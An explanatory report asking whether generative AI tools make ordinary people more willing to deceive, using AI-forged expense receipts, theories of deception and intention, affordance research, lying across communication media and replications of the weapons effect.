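# Does having AI tools at hand make ordinary people more willing to deceive?

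## What would count as a new intention to deceive

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images and other files from a written request. People use them mostly for ordinary work, such as tidying a letter, but the same tools can write a false excuse, make a convincing fake receipt or answer exam questions. Psychologists and economists have long studied how honesty varies with opportunity, and the spread of these tools raises a new version of their question. Does having the tool at hand make people more willing to deceive, or does it only make it easier to do what they were already willing to do? The answer depends largely on what counts as a new intention.

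Suppose an employee paid $48 for lunch with a client and lost the receipt, and her employer won't reimburse her without one. She already has an image generator open because she was using it for a slide. She types in the restaurant, the date and the total, and a minute later she has a picture of a creased till receipt, which she attaches to her claim. Without the generator, she might have asked the restaurant for a copy or accepted the loss. She might also have forged the receipt with a template from the web.

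Some people do what she did. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) gives the results of an online survey of 1,000 American and 1,000 British employees in May 2026. Among the Americans, 6% said they had used AI to replace a lost receipt for a genuine purchase, 15% said they had used it to inflate the value of something they bought, and 19% said they had used it to invent a purchase. Emburse sells expense-management software and profits from alarm about fake receipts, so the figures deserve some caution. They also don't show what the same employees would have done without AI, which is what we would most like to know.

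### Deception without a lie

The employee with the lost receipt leaves the accountant who approves her claim with a false belief, that the document she submitted came from the restaurant. The accountant's belief about the money is true, because the lunch took place and cost $48.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without stating anything, for example by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried, or by keeping quiet. A person can also deceive with a true statement chosen for its misleading implication, which philosophers call a palter. The philosopher James Mahon adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the other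 person's false belief rests. A forged receipt meets this condition because it is manufactured evidence, even if the underlying claim is honest.

The traditional definition counts an act as deception only if someone ends up holding the false belief, so it needs amending for a question about willingness. An employee whose forgery the finance software catches was just as willing to deceive as one whose forgery gets through. In this report, deception therefore means a person's attempt to make someone else believe something they think is false, by words, documents, images or silence.

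This leaves out a borderline case that AI tools probably make more common. The philosopher Thomas Carson counts it as deception when someone causes a false belief that they don't hold themselves, even if they don't know it is false. The encyclopedia's example is a man who has no idea what condition a bridge is in and convinces a woman that it is safe. Someone who submits a machine-written account of events without checking it is in a similar position. That person is careless rather than deceitful on the narrower definition, so using Carson's would lead to a higher count of deception.

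Ordinary users are people who do not deceive for a living and did not get the tool in order to deceive. In Emburse's survey, 40% of the employees who had faked receipts with AI used tools that their employer paid for, presumably for other purposes, so they count as ordinary users. The definition excludes the 9% of respondents who said they had built their own AI tools for generating fake receipts, since they wanted to fake receipts before they had the tool.

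### Intention as a settled plan

The most influential modern account of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued against the view that an intention is just a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. He wrote that "we are planning creatures" and that intentions are typically parts of the plans people use to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. One difference he saw between desires and intentions is that a person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to *intend* both.

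According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention controls conduct, while a desire only influences it. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason from it about how to carry it out.

In the case of the lost receipt, this separates three states of mind that people often confuse. The employee who would like her $48 back has a wish. If she would fake a receipt as long as it took no effort, she has a disposition, which she may never act on in her career. Once she decides to forge the receipt, she has an intention. She stops considering whether to do it and starts working out the details, such as whether the total matches her card statement, and she can no longer also plan to tell the finance office that the original is gone.

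A person may decide to deceive only at the moment of doing it. Philosophers following John Searle distinguish an intention for the future from an intention in action, because people do many things on purpose without planning them first, such as waving an arm. The employee who had never considered forgery until her cursor was in the text box still forges intentionally. Every deception of this kind therefore involves an intention, including those that would have happened without AI, so finding an intention to deceive doesn't show that it is new.

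Plans are also incomplete, which makes it harder to judge whether an intention is new. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as the time to act approaches. The employee already had an innocent plan to get her lunch reimbursed, and she filled a gap in it with a forged receipt. A colleague may have decided weeks ago to pad the next trip's expenses and worked out how only when the image generator became available. Both now intend to make a fake receipt and neither did a month ago, but the colleague already intended to deceive and only lacked a method.

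Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, rejects Bratman's picture and defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. New intentions are easier to form on that view. An employee who has always wanted the money would need only to learn that an image generator can get it for her, because her old desire and new belief would together make up an intention. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because on either account a person can acquire a new intention without any change in what she wants or values.

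### Two senses of "new"

An intention to deceive can be new because the plan is new or because the willingness behind it is new. Someone who was already willing to deceive may form a new plan just because an opportunity arises, but new willingness means that the person has changed.

Health psychologists drew a similar distinction after finding that teenagers often do risky things they never planned to do. The prototype-willingness model, which grew out of that research, has two paths to behaviour, a reasoned one that ends in an intention and a reactive one that produces only a degree of willingness. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* describes willingness in this model as openness to a risky opportunity without any specific plan to take it. Willingness is supposed to predict intention, not the other way round.

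The distinction has been useful in research on driving. *Determinants for Drunk Driving Recidivism* cites a comparison by Elliott and colleagues in which willingness predicted speeding better than intention did. We can only guess whether the same is true of fake receipts, but if it is, a survey that asks people whether they intend to deceive will miss many who later do. Survey measures also don't always separate the two. The National Cancer Institute's guide to these measures lists definitions of intention that include a behavioural plan and the amount of effort a person is willing to exert, and the second of these already includes willingness.

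With the two senses apart, the deceptions in which an AI tool plays a part fall into four cases.

Substitution means using an AI tool to carry out a deception that would have happened anyway. Gaetano (2026) notes in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that before AI, people who faked receipts generally relied on templates from specialised websites. Someone who used a template in 2024 and an image generator in 2026 has changed tools without forming a new intention to deceive.

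In a case of release, a person who already wanted to deceive does so because the tool removes a practical obstacle. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes a "competence barrier" that has eroded, and quotes a finance director, Ray Sang: "AI broadly opened up the opportunity to people who are motivated." In Sang's account, these people already had the motive but lacked the skill to forge a document that would pass as genuine.

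Prompting is different because the person had no such wish. She would have been willing to deceive but had not thought of it until the tool brought the option to mind. The employee with the generator open for her slide may well be an example, because one of the actions the tool made possible happened to match a problem she had that afternoon.

The last of the four cases is changed willingness, in which a person's own standard shifts and she now accepts a deception she would earlier have rejected on reflection. For example, after a year of letting a program improve her accounts of events, making up a receipt may seem to her like another improvement of the same kind. People usually mean this case when they worry that AI will make us dishonest, and it is the only one in which the willingness is new.

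### Telling the cases apart

In all four cases, an observer sees only a fake receipt, made with AI and attached to a claim. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to change the conditions or question the people involved.

| Case | If the tool is absent | If asked beforehand | If tested later without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Deceives by another method | Would do it, or already does | As honest as before |
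| Release | Does not deceive | Would do it if it were easier | As honest as before |
| Prompting | Does not deceive, having never thought of it | Would do it, once the idea comes up | As honest as before, unless the idea has stuck |
| Changed willingness | Would not have deceived at first; may now use another method | Would reject it | Less honest than before |

Taking the tool away is the clearest way to find substitution, because people who were using it in place of templates go back to templates. It works less well for prompting, because an employee who has thought of forging a receipt will still have the idea after the IT department blocks the image generator, and she may use a template if she knows how. Withholding the tool from a randomly chosen group from the start is therefore a better way to measure prompting than removing it from people who have already used it.

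Asking people beforehand also has a problem, because the question puts the option in their heads. Asking employees whether they would fake a receipt reminds them that receipts can be faked. Researchers can address this by questioning only some of the employees and comparing their later conduct with that of the rest. It is harder to correct for people's tendency to overrate their own honesty. An employee who says "never" and then forges a receipt with AI may have changed her standard, or her standard may have been lower all along than she admitted.

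This is why the later test matters most for detecting changed willingness. If a person's standard has changed, the change should appear in tasks where the tool is no help, such as a die-roll task, in which people privately roll a die and are paid by the number they report. A person who was merely released or prompted should report her rolls as honestly as she would have before.

### A simple model

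A small formula helps to keep track of what a tool might be changing. For a given person on a given occasion,

chance of deceiving = q × Pr(g > k + m + e)

Here q is the chance that the option comes to mind. The gain g must then exceed the sum of the effort k, the moral discomfort m and the expected penalty e. Moral discomfort comes from seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest, and the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the consequences. The formula uses a probability, Pr, because g, k, m and e vary from person to person and from day to day.

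Some invented dollar values can illustrate the lost receipt example. The employee would gain $48 by forging the receipt. Doing it in a photo editor would take time and trouble worth $40 to her, and her discomfort and the expected penalty add $15 and $5. The total is $60, more than the gain, so she doesn't forge it. With the image generator, the effort drops to $1 and the total to $21, so she does. If her discomfort were $60, she wouldn't forge the receipt even if it took no effort.

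The same arithmetic applies to everyone, and it limits how much release can occur. When effort falls from 40 to 1, the only people who start forging are those whose gain, minus moral cost and expected penalty, is between 1 and 40. People above that range were already forging, and people below it won't start however convenient the tool becomes. For receipts, effort may already be close to its minimum. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, wrote in November 2025 that the right prompt can produce the texture of thermal paper and simulate creases. It also reported that the fakes can be very hard to detect, which lowers the expected penalty (e) as well as the effort (k).

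Release is a fall in k or e, prompting is a rise in q, and changed willingness is a fall in m. In substitution, k also falls, but for someone who was already over the threshold, so the fall changes the method of deception but not the number of deceptions.

The fit is imperfect in one case, where a tool lowers m without changing anyone's standards. This could happen if typing a request feels less like forgery than cutting and pasting a restaurant's logo does. An employee in that position would still condemn the act on reflection, and her discomfort should return when the tool is gone. Her case is closer to release than to changed willingness, but the obstacle removed is her discomfort rather than a difficulty with the software. Experiments on delegation, where another person or a machine carries out the task, bear directly on how often this happens.

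Because the formula multiplies the two chances, a tool that both reminds people of deception and makes it easier adds more deception than the two effects would separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance that deceiving looks worthwhile from 0.1 to 0.3. Deception rises from 2% of occasions to 15%. Of those 13 extra points, easier forgery alone would have produced 4 and the reminder alone 3. The other 6 come from people who had not thought of forging a receipt and would have found it too much trouble if they had. It seems best to count them as prompted, since they did not already want to deceive.

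The formula also treats the two factors as independent, which they surely are not. People who would gain most from a fake receipt have had the most reason to think of one already. A reminder therefore gives the idea mainly to people who are less tempted, so multiplying the averages will tend to overstate its effect.

In real data, seldom does only one term change. In Emburse's survey, 27% of American employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, and another 20% had considered it. Emburse reports rises of 3% and 11% in these groups since a 2024 survey, but the comparison doesn't show which term changed. q may have gone up, with more people having the thought and few acting on it. Emburse's own explanation is money trouble, partly from slow reimbursement, which would work through g. No one needs AI to claim for a personal purchase, and the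 two surveys came from different polling firms with differently drawn samples.

### One thousand people

The following numbers are invented too. Of 1,000 employees, 50 submitted a fake receipt in the year before image generators became good. The next year, 30 of those 50 switched to the new tool and 20 kept their old methods. Another 40 people were released, 25 were prompted, and 5 changed their standards.

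People now use the tool in 100 deceptions, of which 30 are by people who switched to it and 70 are additional, so the total has risen from 50 to 120. If a new intention means a plan to deceive that did not exist before, the tool has produced about 70, or somewhat fewer if some of the released already had a half-made plan and were waiting for a chance. If it means a willingness to deceive that did not exist before, the tool has produced 5.

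Counting only the 100 AI-made receipts would overstate the tool's effect on the amount of deception, and would overstate its effect on people's standards twentyfold. Measuring only standards would show almost no effect, even though deception had more than doubled. Researchers could present either result as an answer to whether AI makes people more willing to deceive.

The figures that companies publish are mostly of the first kind. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-generated fakes in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, they made up 70.8% of the fake receipts it detected, according to the Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. Suppose there were 100 template fakes at the start. If 71 of the forgers switched to AI and nobody else joined in, the AI share would be about 71%, with no increase in deception. If all 100 kept using templates and other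 people added 242 AI fakes, the share would also be about 71%, but the number of fakes would more than triple. AppZen's co-founder also said that fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts, which seems at odds with a survey in which four in ten employees admit to having made one.

The dollar amounts on the fake receipts are a little more informative. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. They averaged roughly $100 each, compared with $182 for the older template fakes. Release would produce that pattern, because smaller gains become worth the trouble when faking takes less effort. Experienced forgers would also produce it if they kept each claim below the limit for automatic approval, which is how PYMNTS interprets the difference.

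If changed willingness is as rare as in the invented example, it would be hard to detect even in a good experiment. Suppose researchers gave the tool to one group for a year, kept it from another, and then tested everyone's honesty without it. Suppose they could also observe every act of cheating, which a die-roll task does not allow. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55 cheats in 1,000 people and 50 in 1,000 at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 31,000 people in each group.

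## How a tool brings an action to mind

The employee with the lost receipt could have forged one at any time in her career with scissors and a photocopier, but the idea hadn't occurred to her until that afternoon. Ease alone doesn't explain why it did, because the generator could make her a fake parking permit or doctor's note just as easily, and she hasn't thought of either. Something raised the chance that this particular idea would occur to her, which is q in the formula. Since the 1970s, psychologists and designers have studied how objects bring actions to mind, mostly with chairs, doors and teapots.

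### From possible to chosen

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In one of his examples, a flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, so a bench that an adult can sit on may be an obstacle to a child. An affordance is therefore a relation between an animal and its surroundings. People judge some affordances well. In the first published experiment on them, by Warren in 1984, participants said which stairs they could climb. Their answers were correct and varied with leg length, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS).

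Gibson also held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone wants it. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts us only when we have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the box always affords posting letters to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system. He said a need affects only whether the person attends to the box. Likewise, the employee's image generator afforded her a fake receipt every day she used it for slides, provided her employer accepted pictures of receipts. That condition corresponds to the postal system in Gibson's example.

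Availability in this sense doesn't reliably predict which actions people will think of. A typical situation contains thousands of affordances, according to the OECS, and people overlook most of them and act on very few of those they notice.

Designers care mainly about the affordances that people notice. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought Gibson's word into design in a 1988 book, but changed its meaning. He admitted in a 1999 essay that he had really been writing about *perceived* affordances, the actions a user believes to be possible. On a computer screen, these can differ from the actions that are actually possible. A user can click on any pixel, so drawing a button adds no new place to click. The button leads users to expect that a click there will do something useful, but only if they have learned the convention.

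In his 2008 ACM Interactions column, *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman wanted designers to replace "affordance" with "signifier", his word for any perceivable cue, whether or not someone put it there on purpose. A late passenger can tell from an empty platform that the train has gone, and walkers can find a short cut by the worn track across a lawn. AI products have deliberate signifiers, such as buttons and sample prompts, but their users also leave unintended ones. For example, an employee who finds a colleague's fake receipt in the printer tray learns what the AI generator can do.

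A person can notice a possible action without being drawn to it. Withagen, de Poel and colleagues argued in *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012) that some affordances also attract or repel, depending on the person's relationship to the situation. *Creating Affording Situations* describes a very small trial in which nine people lifted a jug several times, and all but one consistently used the hand the handle pointed to. Most felt some pull to use that hand, even when they might have preferred the other.

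The fake receipt doesn't attract an employee who kept all her receipts, but it may strongly attract one who is $48 short. A third employee, just as much out of pocket, may recoil as soon as the idea appears, in which case her moral discomfort has deterred her before she deliberates. In *The Field of Invitations*, Withagen (2023) later distinguished affordances from invitations more sharply, arguing that we need both concepts to understand some of what people do.

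The final step is choosing an action. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed that the brain starts preparing several available actions at once, and that these compete until one wins. On the traditional view, the brain first builds a picture of the world, then decides, then prepares a movement. Part of the case for Cisek's "affordance competition hypothesis" is anatomical. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* notes that researchers have credited a single region of the parietal cortex with controlling gaze, representing space around the body and representing how much an option is worth, which the traditional view would assign to separate stages.

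There is behavioural evidence too. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people took longer to respond when choosing between two targets than when reaching for one. They were also better at stopping themselves with two targets, as one would expect if two half-prepared movements weaken each other.

If slower decisions work in a similar way, the employee's options of emailing the restaurant, accepting the loss and forging the receipt also compete, so anything that strengthens one weakens the others. An expenses form with a button for requesting a copy from the restaurant might then reduce forgery without making it harder or mentioning it. But this is speculative, because the evidence concerns arm movements that people start within a second or so.

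### Ten milliseconds

The best-known experiments on whether seeing an object prepares people to act use photographs of things with handles. In *On the relations between seen objects and components of potential actions* (1998), Tucker and Ellis asked people to judge quickly whether a pictured object was upright or upside down, and to answer by pressing a key. People responded faster when the handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, even though the handle's side was irrelevant to the answer. Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object automatically prepares parts of the actions a person could perform with it, and that intentions operate on movements the brain has already begun to prepare.

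If they were right, some preparation for an action comes before the intention to act, and seeing a tool might start a person towards an act she has not yet considered. But the effect is small. Azaad, Laham and Shields combined 88 effects from 2,359 participants in *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) and estimated an average of 0.106 in standardised units, or about 10 milliseconds on responses that typically take more than half a second.

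The effect is also hard to reproduce. Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, tested 68 people under a plan registered in advance. Each participant completed 320 trials, judging whether an object was upright in half of them and what colour it was in the other half. In the upright task, responses averaged 623 milliseconds whether or not the handle matched the hand. The two averages differed by about a fifth of a millisecond, in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

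In a second experiment, another 68 people fixed their eyes above or below the object. A matching handle made them 13 milliseconds faster, but only when the object lay in the lower half of the visual field, where people handle objects most often. Even there, the reported statistics imply that only about two-thirds of participants were faster with a matching handle, if individual differences followed a bell curve.

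Yu, Abrams and Zacks (2014) also had trouble when they tried to replicate the original result in seven experiments. In *Exploring the Role of Action Consequences in the Handle-Response Compatibility Effect* (2020), Scerrati, D'Ascenzo and colleagues list that work among more than a dozen papers with null or reversed effects, and they also list a good number of successful replications.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect when it does appear. A handle that sticks out to the right may speed up the right hand just because both are on the right, without the person thinking of grasping it. Warman and colleagues cite a study of teapot silhouettes that supports this explanation, in which people were faster on the side of the spout. They also cite evidence against it, from an experiment that placed objects in front of or behind a clear screen. The handle mattered only when the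 object was in front, where a person could have picked it up.

Even if the affordance explanation is correct, it tells us little about a considered plan to lie. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use* (Osiurak, Federico and colleagues, 2020) argues that the handle effect shows at best a readiness to grasp an object, not to use it for its function. Many different tools can have the same handle, so seeing it can't prepare someone for the distinctive use of any one of them. Forging a receipt is even further removed from grasping than ordinary tool use is. An open text box might conceivably prepare the fingers for typing, but people type the same way to forge a receipt as to make an honest slide.

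The experiments also can't measure willingness, because participants have to press a key on every trial. The handle can change how quickly they act but not whether they act, and they gain nothing by taking the action it brings to mind. But the employee can change her mind at any point before she attaches the picture.

Preparing a movement is different from making it, even for simple grasping. *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* reports handle effects of 12 to 18 milliseconds in healthy people, and a very large one in the affected hand of a patient with alien hand syndrome, a condition in which a hand moves without its owner intending it. It seems that healthy people automatically suppress prepared movements and that this patient did not. The handle experiments therefore support only the claim that seeing an object can begin to prepare a movement.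 Whether seeing a tool makes people more likely to do harm with it is a separate question, which psychologists have tested with weapons.

### Lying by telephone and email

Research on communication tools comes closer, because it counts lies. In *Deception and Design* (2004), Jeffrey Hancock, Jennifer Thom-Santelli and Thompson Ritchie had about 30 students record all their social interactions for a week, along with the lies they told in them. The students were most likely to lie on the telephone, which neither of two existing theories had predicted. One theory held that lying is uncomfortable, so people should prefer to do it at a distance and lie most by email. According to the other, people should lie most face to face, because lying is delicate and calls for tone of voice and quick feedback.

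| Medium | Both people present at the same time | Normally leaves no record | People are in different places | Lying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37% |
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | No | 27% |
| Instant messaging | Mostly | No | Yes | 21% |
| Email | No | No | Yes | 14% |

Hancock and colleagues explained the order with a feature-based model, in which each of the three features in the table makes lying more likely. Most everyday lies are unplanned. Somebody asks why you missed the party, the true answer is awkward, and you have about a second to reply. Such moments are common in live conversation and rare in email. Lying is safer when there is no record, and distance lets people lie about where they are or what they are doing. In the formula, live conversation raises q, while the other two features mainly lower the expected penalty.

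The ranking has held up fairly well. David Markowitz (2022) repeated the study with 250 people and added newer media, and again found the most lying in telephone and video calls and the least in email. But the differences between media were small, and who was communicating predicted the rate of lying better than which medium they used. Neither study assigned people to a medium, and people choose between a call and an email partly based on what they have to say and to whom. Some of the gap between the telephone and email may therefore reflect the conversations people have on each.

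On the telephone, the cue to lie comes from the other person's question, not from the device itself, as it might with a button. The telephone matters because it brings the question at a moment when an answer is due. Instant messaging added another pressure, since people who are always connected have to account for not replying. In *Butler Lies*, Hancock, Jeremy Birnholtz and colleagues (2009) gave the name "butler lies" to the small lies people tell to manage this, such as "sorry, just saw your message" or "got to go, dinner's ready". Butlers once did the same for their employers by telling callers that the master was not at home.

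In one study, 50 users of instant messaging rated each message for honesty as they sent it. About a tenth of the messages were lies, and about a fifth of those lies (roughly 2% of all messages) were butler lies, which people tell to avoid or end a conversation. The tool created the awkward situation and also made the lie easy to believe, because the recipient couldn't see what the sender was doing. The study doesn't show that messaging increased the total number of such lies. As the name suggests, people had ways of avoiding callers long before they had status icons, so some butler lies surely replaced lies they would have told by other means.

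### An empty box, a button and a label

With AI products, the cue can be part of the tool. A student who has written only two paragraphs of an essay due in the morning might have open an empty chat box, a word processor with a button marked "Write full draft", or the home page of a service that promises essays no teacher can tell from her own. All three tools can produce a finished essay, but they differ in how likely they are to make her think of handing in work she did not write.

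An empty chat box lets a user do almost anything she can put into words, but it shows her hardly any of those options. She has to write the request herself, so she generally has to have the idea first. A chat box is therefore likely to help mainly people who already meant to deceive, or who wanted to but lacked the means.

Habit weakens this conclusion. Gibson remarked that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for, and a student who has used a chatbot for a year knows in the same way that it answers questions. She may paste in the essay title just to see what comes back, and think of submitting the essay only once she has it, when there is very little left to do. Just hearing that three classmates did it last week can have the same effect as the track across the lawn.

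The button is there when she needs it, and she doesn't have to word a request. It makes everyone who opens the document think of getting a full draft, including students who would never have asked for one. She could still use the draft as a model and write her own, so how much the button raises q depends on how close its output is to the finished deception. "Suggest an outline" leaves more room for honest use than "Write it in my style". With butler lies, the suggestion may already be the finished deception. If a messaging app offers "Sorry, just saw this!" as a one-tap reply, the user only has to recognise that the lie is convenient. Assistants that give such advice without being asked raise further problems, which experiments have begun to address.

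The labelled service has the most explicit signifier of the three, but most people who see its home page went looking for it and so already had the idea. Those who sign up in order to pass off its work aren't ordinary users. Its advertisements, however, reach people who weren't looking. The start-up Cluely launched in 2025 with the slogan "cheat on everything", which brought the option to mind for anyone who read it. Some will have recoiled, because a label that calls the act cheating reminds people that it is wrong, unlike a button marked "Write it in my style".

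How many people get an idea from a cue depends heavily on who sees it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 students have unfinished essays tonight, and 200 of them would think of submitting machine-written work without any cue. An empty box gives the idea to 2% of the other 800, or 16 students. A button that everyone sees gives it to a quarter of the 800, or 200 students. Sixty students visit the labelled service's home page, but 50 of them already had the idea, so the page gives it to 10 at most. If the service also advertises to 300 students at random, about 240 of them will not already have had the idea, and the slogan could give it to all 240.

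The preset button seems the most likely of the three to make people who got a tool for honest reasons think of deception. A label may have a stronger effect on each person who sees it, but it needs advertising to reach people who weren't already looking.

Researchers could test this directly by giving students a hard assignment and randomly assigning them to one of the three interfaces or to no AI. Before the students start, the researchers would ask them to list every way they could get the assignment done. The share who list handing in machine-written work would estimate q before effort or fear of getting caught affects what anyone does. The estimate would probably be low, since some students will think of that option and leave it off the list.

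## Whether the sight of a tool prompts its use: the weapons effect

The handle experiments measured how quickly people pressed a key, while research on weapons comes closer to misconduct because it measures how much people will hurt someone. Its central idea, the weapons effect, is that seeing a gun makes people more aggressive, even if they never pick it up. If guns have this effect, a tool that people associate with deception might make them more deceptive just by being on the screen.

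In *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*, Berkowitz and LePage (1967) assumed that guns make murder easier for people who already want to commit it, which is a case of release. They asked whether a gun could also make an angry person more violent than he would have been without it.

### Guns beside the shock key

The participants were 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin, who thought they were in a study of how the body reacts to stress. Each was paired with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenter. The participant had five minutes to list ideas for improving a pop singer's record sales and public image, while the partner supposedly worked on how to sell used cars. They would then grade each other's ideas with electric shocks, from one for very good work to ten for very bad.

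The participant received his grade first, either one shock or seven, regardless of his ideas. Men who got seven shocks rated themselves as angrier. The participant then went to the room with the shock key to grade his partner. Some men found the key alone on the table. Others found a 12-gauge shotgun and a .38-calibre revolver beside it, and the experimenter asked them to disregard the guns. He told half of these men that the guns were part of their partner's research, and the other half that someone else must have left them there. A final group of 10 men, all given seven shocks, found badminton racquets and shuttlecocks instead. The other six groups had 15 men each.

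The table gives the average number of shocks that the participants delivered.

| Objects beside the shock key | Men who had received one shock | Men who had received seven shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Guns said to be the partner's | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Guns said to be someone else's | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | No such group | 4.60 |

Among the provoked men, those who saw guns gave an average of 1.0 to 1.4 more shocks than those who saw a bare table. Only the larger difference, for guns that supposedly belonged to the partner, was statistically significant, although both gun groups gave significantly more shocks than the badminton group. The men who had received a single shock gave slightly fewer when guns were present, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Berkowitz and LePage also measured how long the shocks lasted, and found no reliable difference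 among the provoked groups.

No one used the guns, and every participant gave his shocks with the same key, so the guns did not make hurting the partner easier. They can't have given anyone the idea of shocking him either, because the experimenter had told every participant to do it. So neither the effort k nor the chance q of thinking of the act in the earlier formula changed. If the result is real, then when guns were in view, the provoked men either wanted to hurt their partner more or felt less discomfort about it. For the employee with the lost receipt, the equivalent would be overstating her mileage on a paper form because an image generator was open on her screen.

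### From the gun to the hostile act

Berkowitz thought the process was close to automatic. In his account, people learn to associate guns with aggression, and an angry person is especially responsive to such cues. Later researchers gave thoughts a larger role. *The weapons priming effect* (2016), a blog post about this research, summarises the usual account, in which a gun makes aggressive thoughts more accessible and these thoughts make aggressive behaviour more likely. The General Aggression Model, a theory that many researchers in the field use, adds that people with aggressive thoughts in mind are quicker to see hostility in others. On this view, a man who has just noticed a gun is more likely to think that someone who bumps into him in a queue did it on purpose, and to respond aggressively.

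The first step has some support. In *Does the gun pull the trigger?* (1998), Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow asked people to read words aloud as fast as they could, right after seeing the name of a weapon or, in a second experiment, a picture of one. Identifying a weapon made people faster at reading aggressive words.

But Arlin Benjamin, one of the three authors, later pointed out that a small group of colleagues and their students had run nearly all the experiments on this step, using very similar methods. In *Postscript to the Preceding*, Benjamin (2024) could name only one successful replication by an outsider, in a master's thesis that seems never to have been published.

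Large tests have given little support to the next step, in which hostile thoughts lead people to see others as more hostile. In 1979, the psychologists Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported that people who had worked with hostile phrases judged a man in a story to be about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. When 26 laboratories repeated the study in 2018, the difference was 0.07 points. Wyer had warned beforehand that the setting might matter, because the original participants sat in small groups in a laboratory and the new ones in lecture halls.

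In *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) therefore moved the study back into laboratories, this time using 29. Participants unscrambled 30 sentences, either 24 or none of which described aggressive acts such as "hit his face". They then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous and rated how hostile he was. The effect was 0.09 standardised units among the 2,123 participants given the original materials, and 0.05 among the 2,579 given new materials that each laboratory wrote and tested for its own participants. Neither effect differed significantly from zero.

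The 29 laboratories used scrambled sentences, and a real shotgun may well prompt stronger thoughts than those do. But the proposed mechanism requires hostile thoughts to affect how people judge others, and the laboratories could not produce that effect under conditions they had chosen to favour it.

### The replication record

Other researchers soon tried to repeat the Wisconsin experiment, with mixed results. In 1971, Desmond Ellis and colleagues gave 104 people the chance to shock a partner after receiving zero, two or eight shocks. Weapons did not increase the number of shocks people gave, and in some conditions they reduced it. In a 1975 study of 100 Swedish schoolboys, Ann Frodi found that weapons did increase the number of shocks, but they did so whether or not the boys were angry, unlike in the Wisconsin experiment.

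Monte Page and Rick Scheidt, whose 1971 paper called the weapons effect "elusive", suspected that participants were guessing the purpose of the study. A student who finds a shotgun next to a shock key may well conclude that the experimenter wants to see aggression, and comply. Berkowitz and LePage had anticipated this objection, and replied that no participant had voiced suspicion about the guns and that the guns had not affected the men who weren't angry, who could presumably have guessed just as easily. They had also excluded 39 other men, more than half of them for suspecting the partner. Among the excluded men who had been provoked, those who saw guns gave an average of 5.83 shocks and the rest gave 4.50.

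This reply is reasonable but not decisive. People who have guessed the purpose of a study don't always admit it, and a man who has just received seven shocks has an excuse to do what the experimenter seems to want. Suspicion can also reduce aggression, by putting people on their best behaviour.

Michael Carlson, Amy Marcus-Newhall and Norman Miller relied on that second possibility in their 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Averaged across all the experiments that used only weapons as cues, the effect on aggression was close to zero. They argued that two opposite effects were cancelling out, because weapons made unsuspecting people more aggressive, by about 0.3 standardised units, and made suspicious people less aggressive. This may be right, since experimenters in some of the studies had deliberately made participants aware of the hypothesis or worried about being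 judged. In other studies, the only evidence of suspicion came from interviews after the session, and dividing participants into groups afterwards can easily produce a pattern by chance.

The overall average, recalculated from their tables, is 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.32. In the Wisconsin experiment, the difference between the men who saw their partner's guns and those who saw a bare table is about 1.06 on the same scale, about twenty times as large.

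However, the early failures are not strong evidence against a small effect. The typical group in Carlson's data had about 11 people. An experiment comparing two groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about one time in ten, so most experiments would have failed even if weapons did make people somewhat more aggressive. With evidence this weak, reviewers could argue for or against the effect. Benjamin recalls two chapters in the same book from the early 1990s that covered mostly the same studies and reached opposite conclusions about whether the effect existed.

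In 2017, Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman published a much larger meta-analysis, combining 151 effects from 78 studies with 7,668 participants. They reported that the presence of weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggression itself. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard then asked for their data. According to Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged*, he found a common mistake in how they had combined outcomes or subgroups from the same study. Kepes confirmed the mistake and told the journal, which published an expression of concern, a formal notice that readers should treat a paper with caution.

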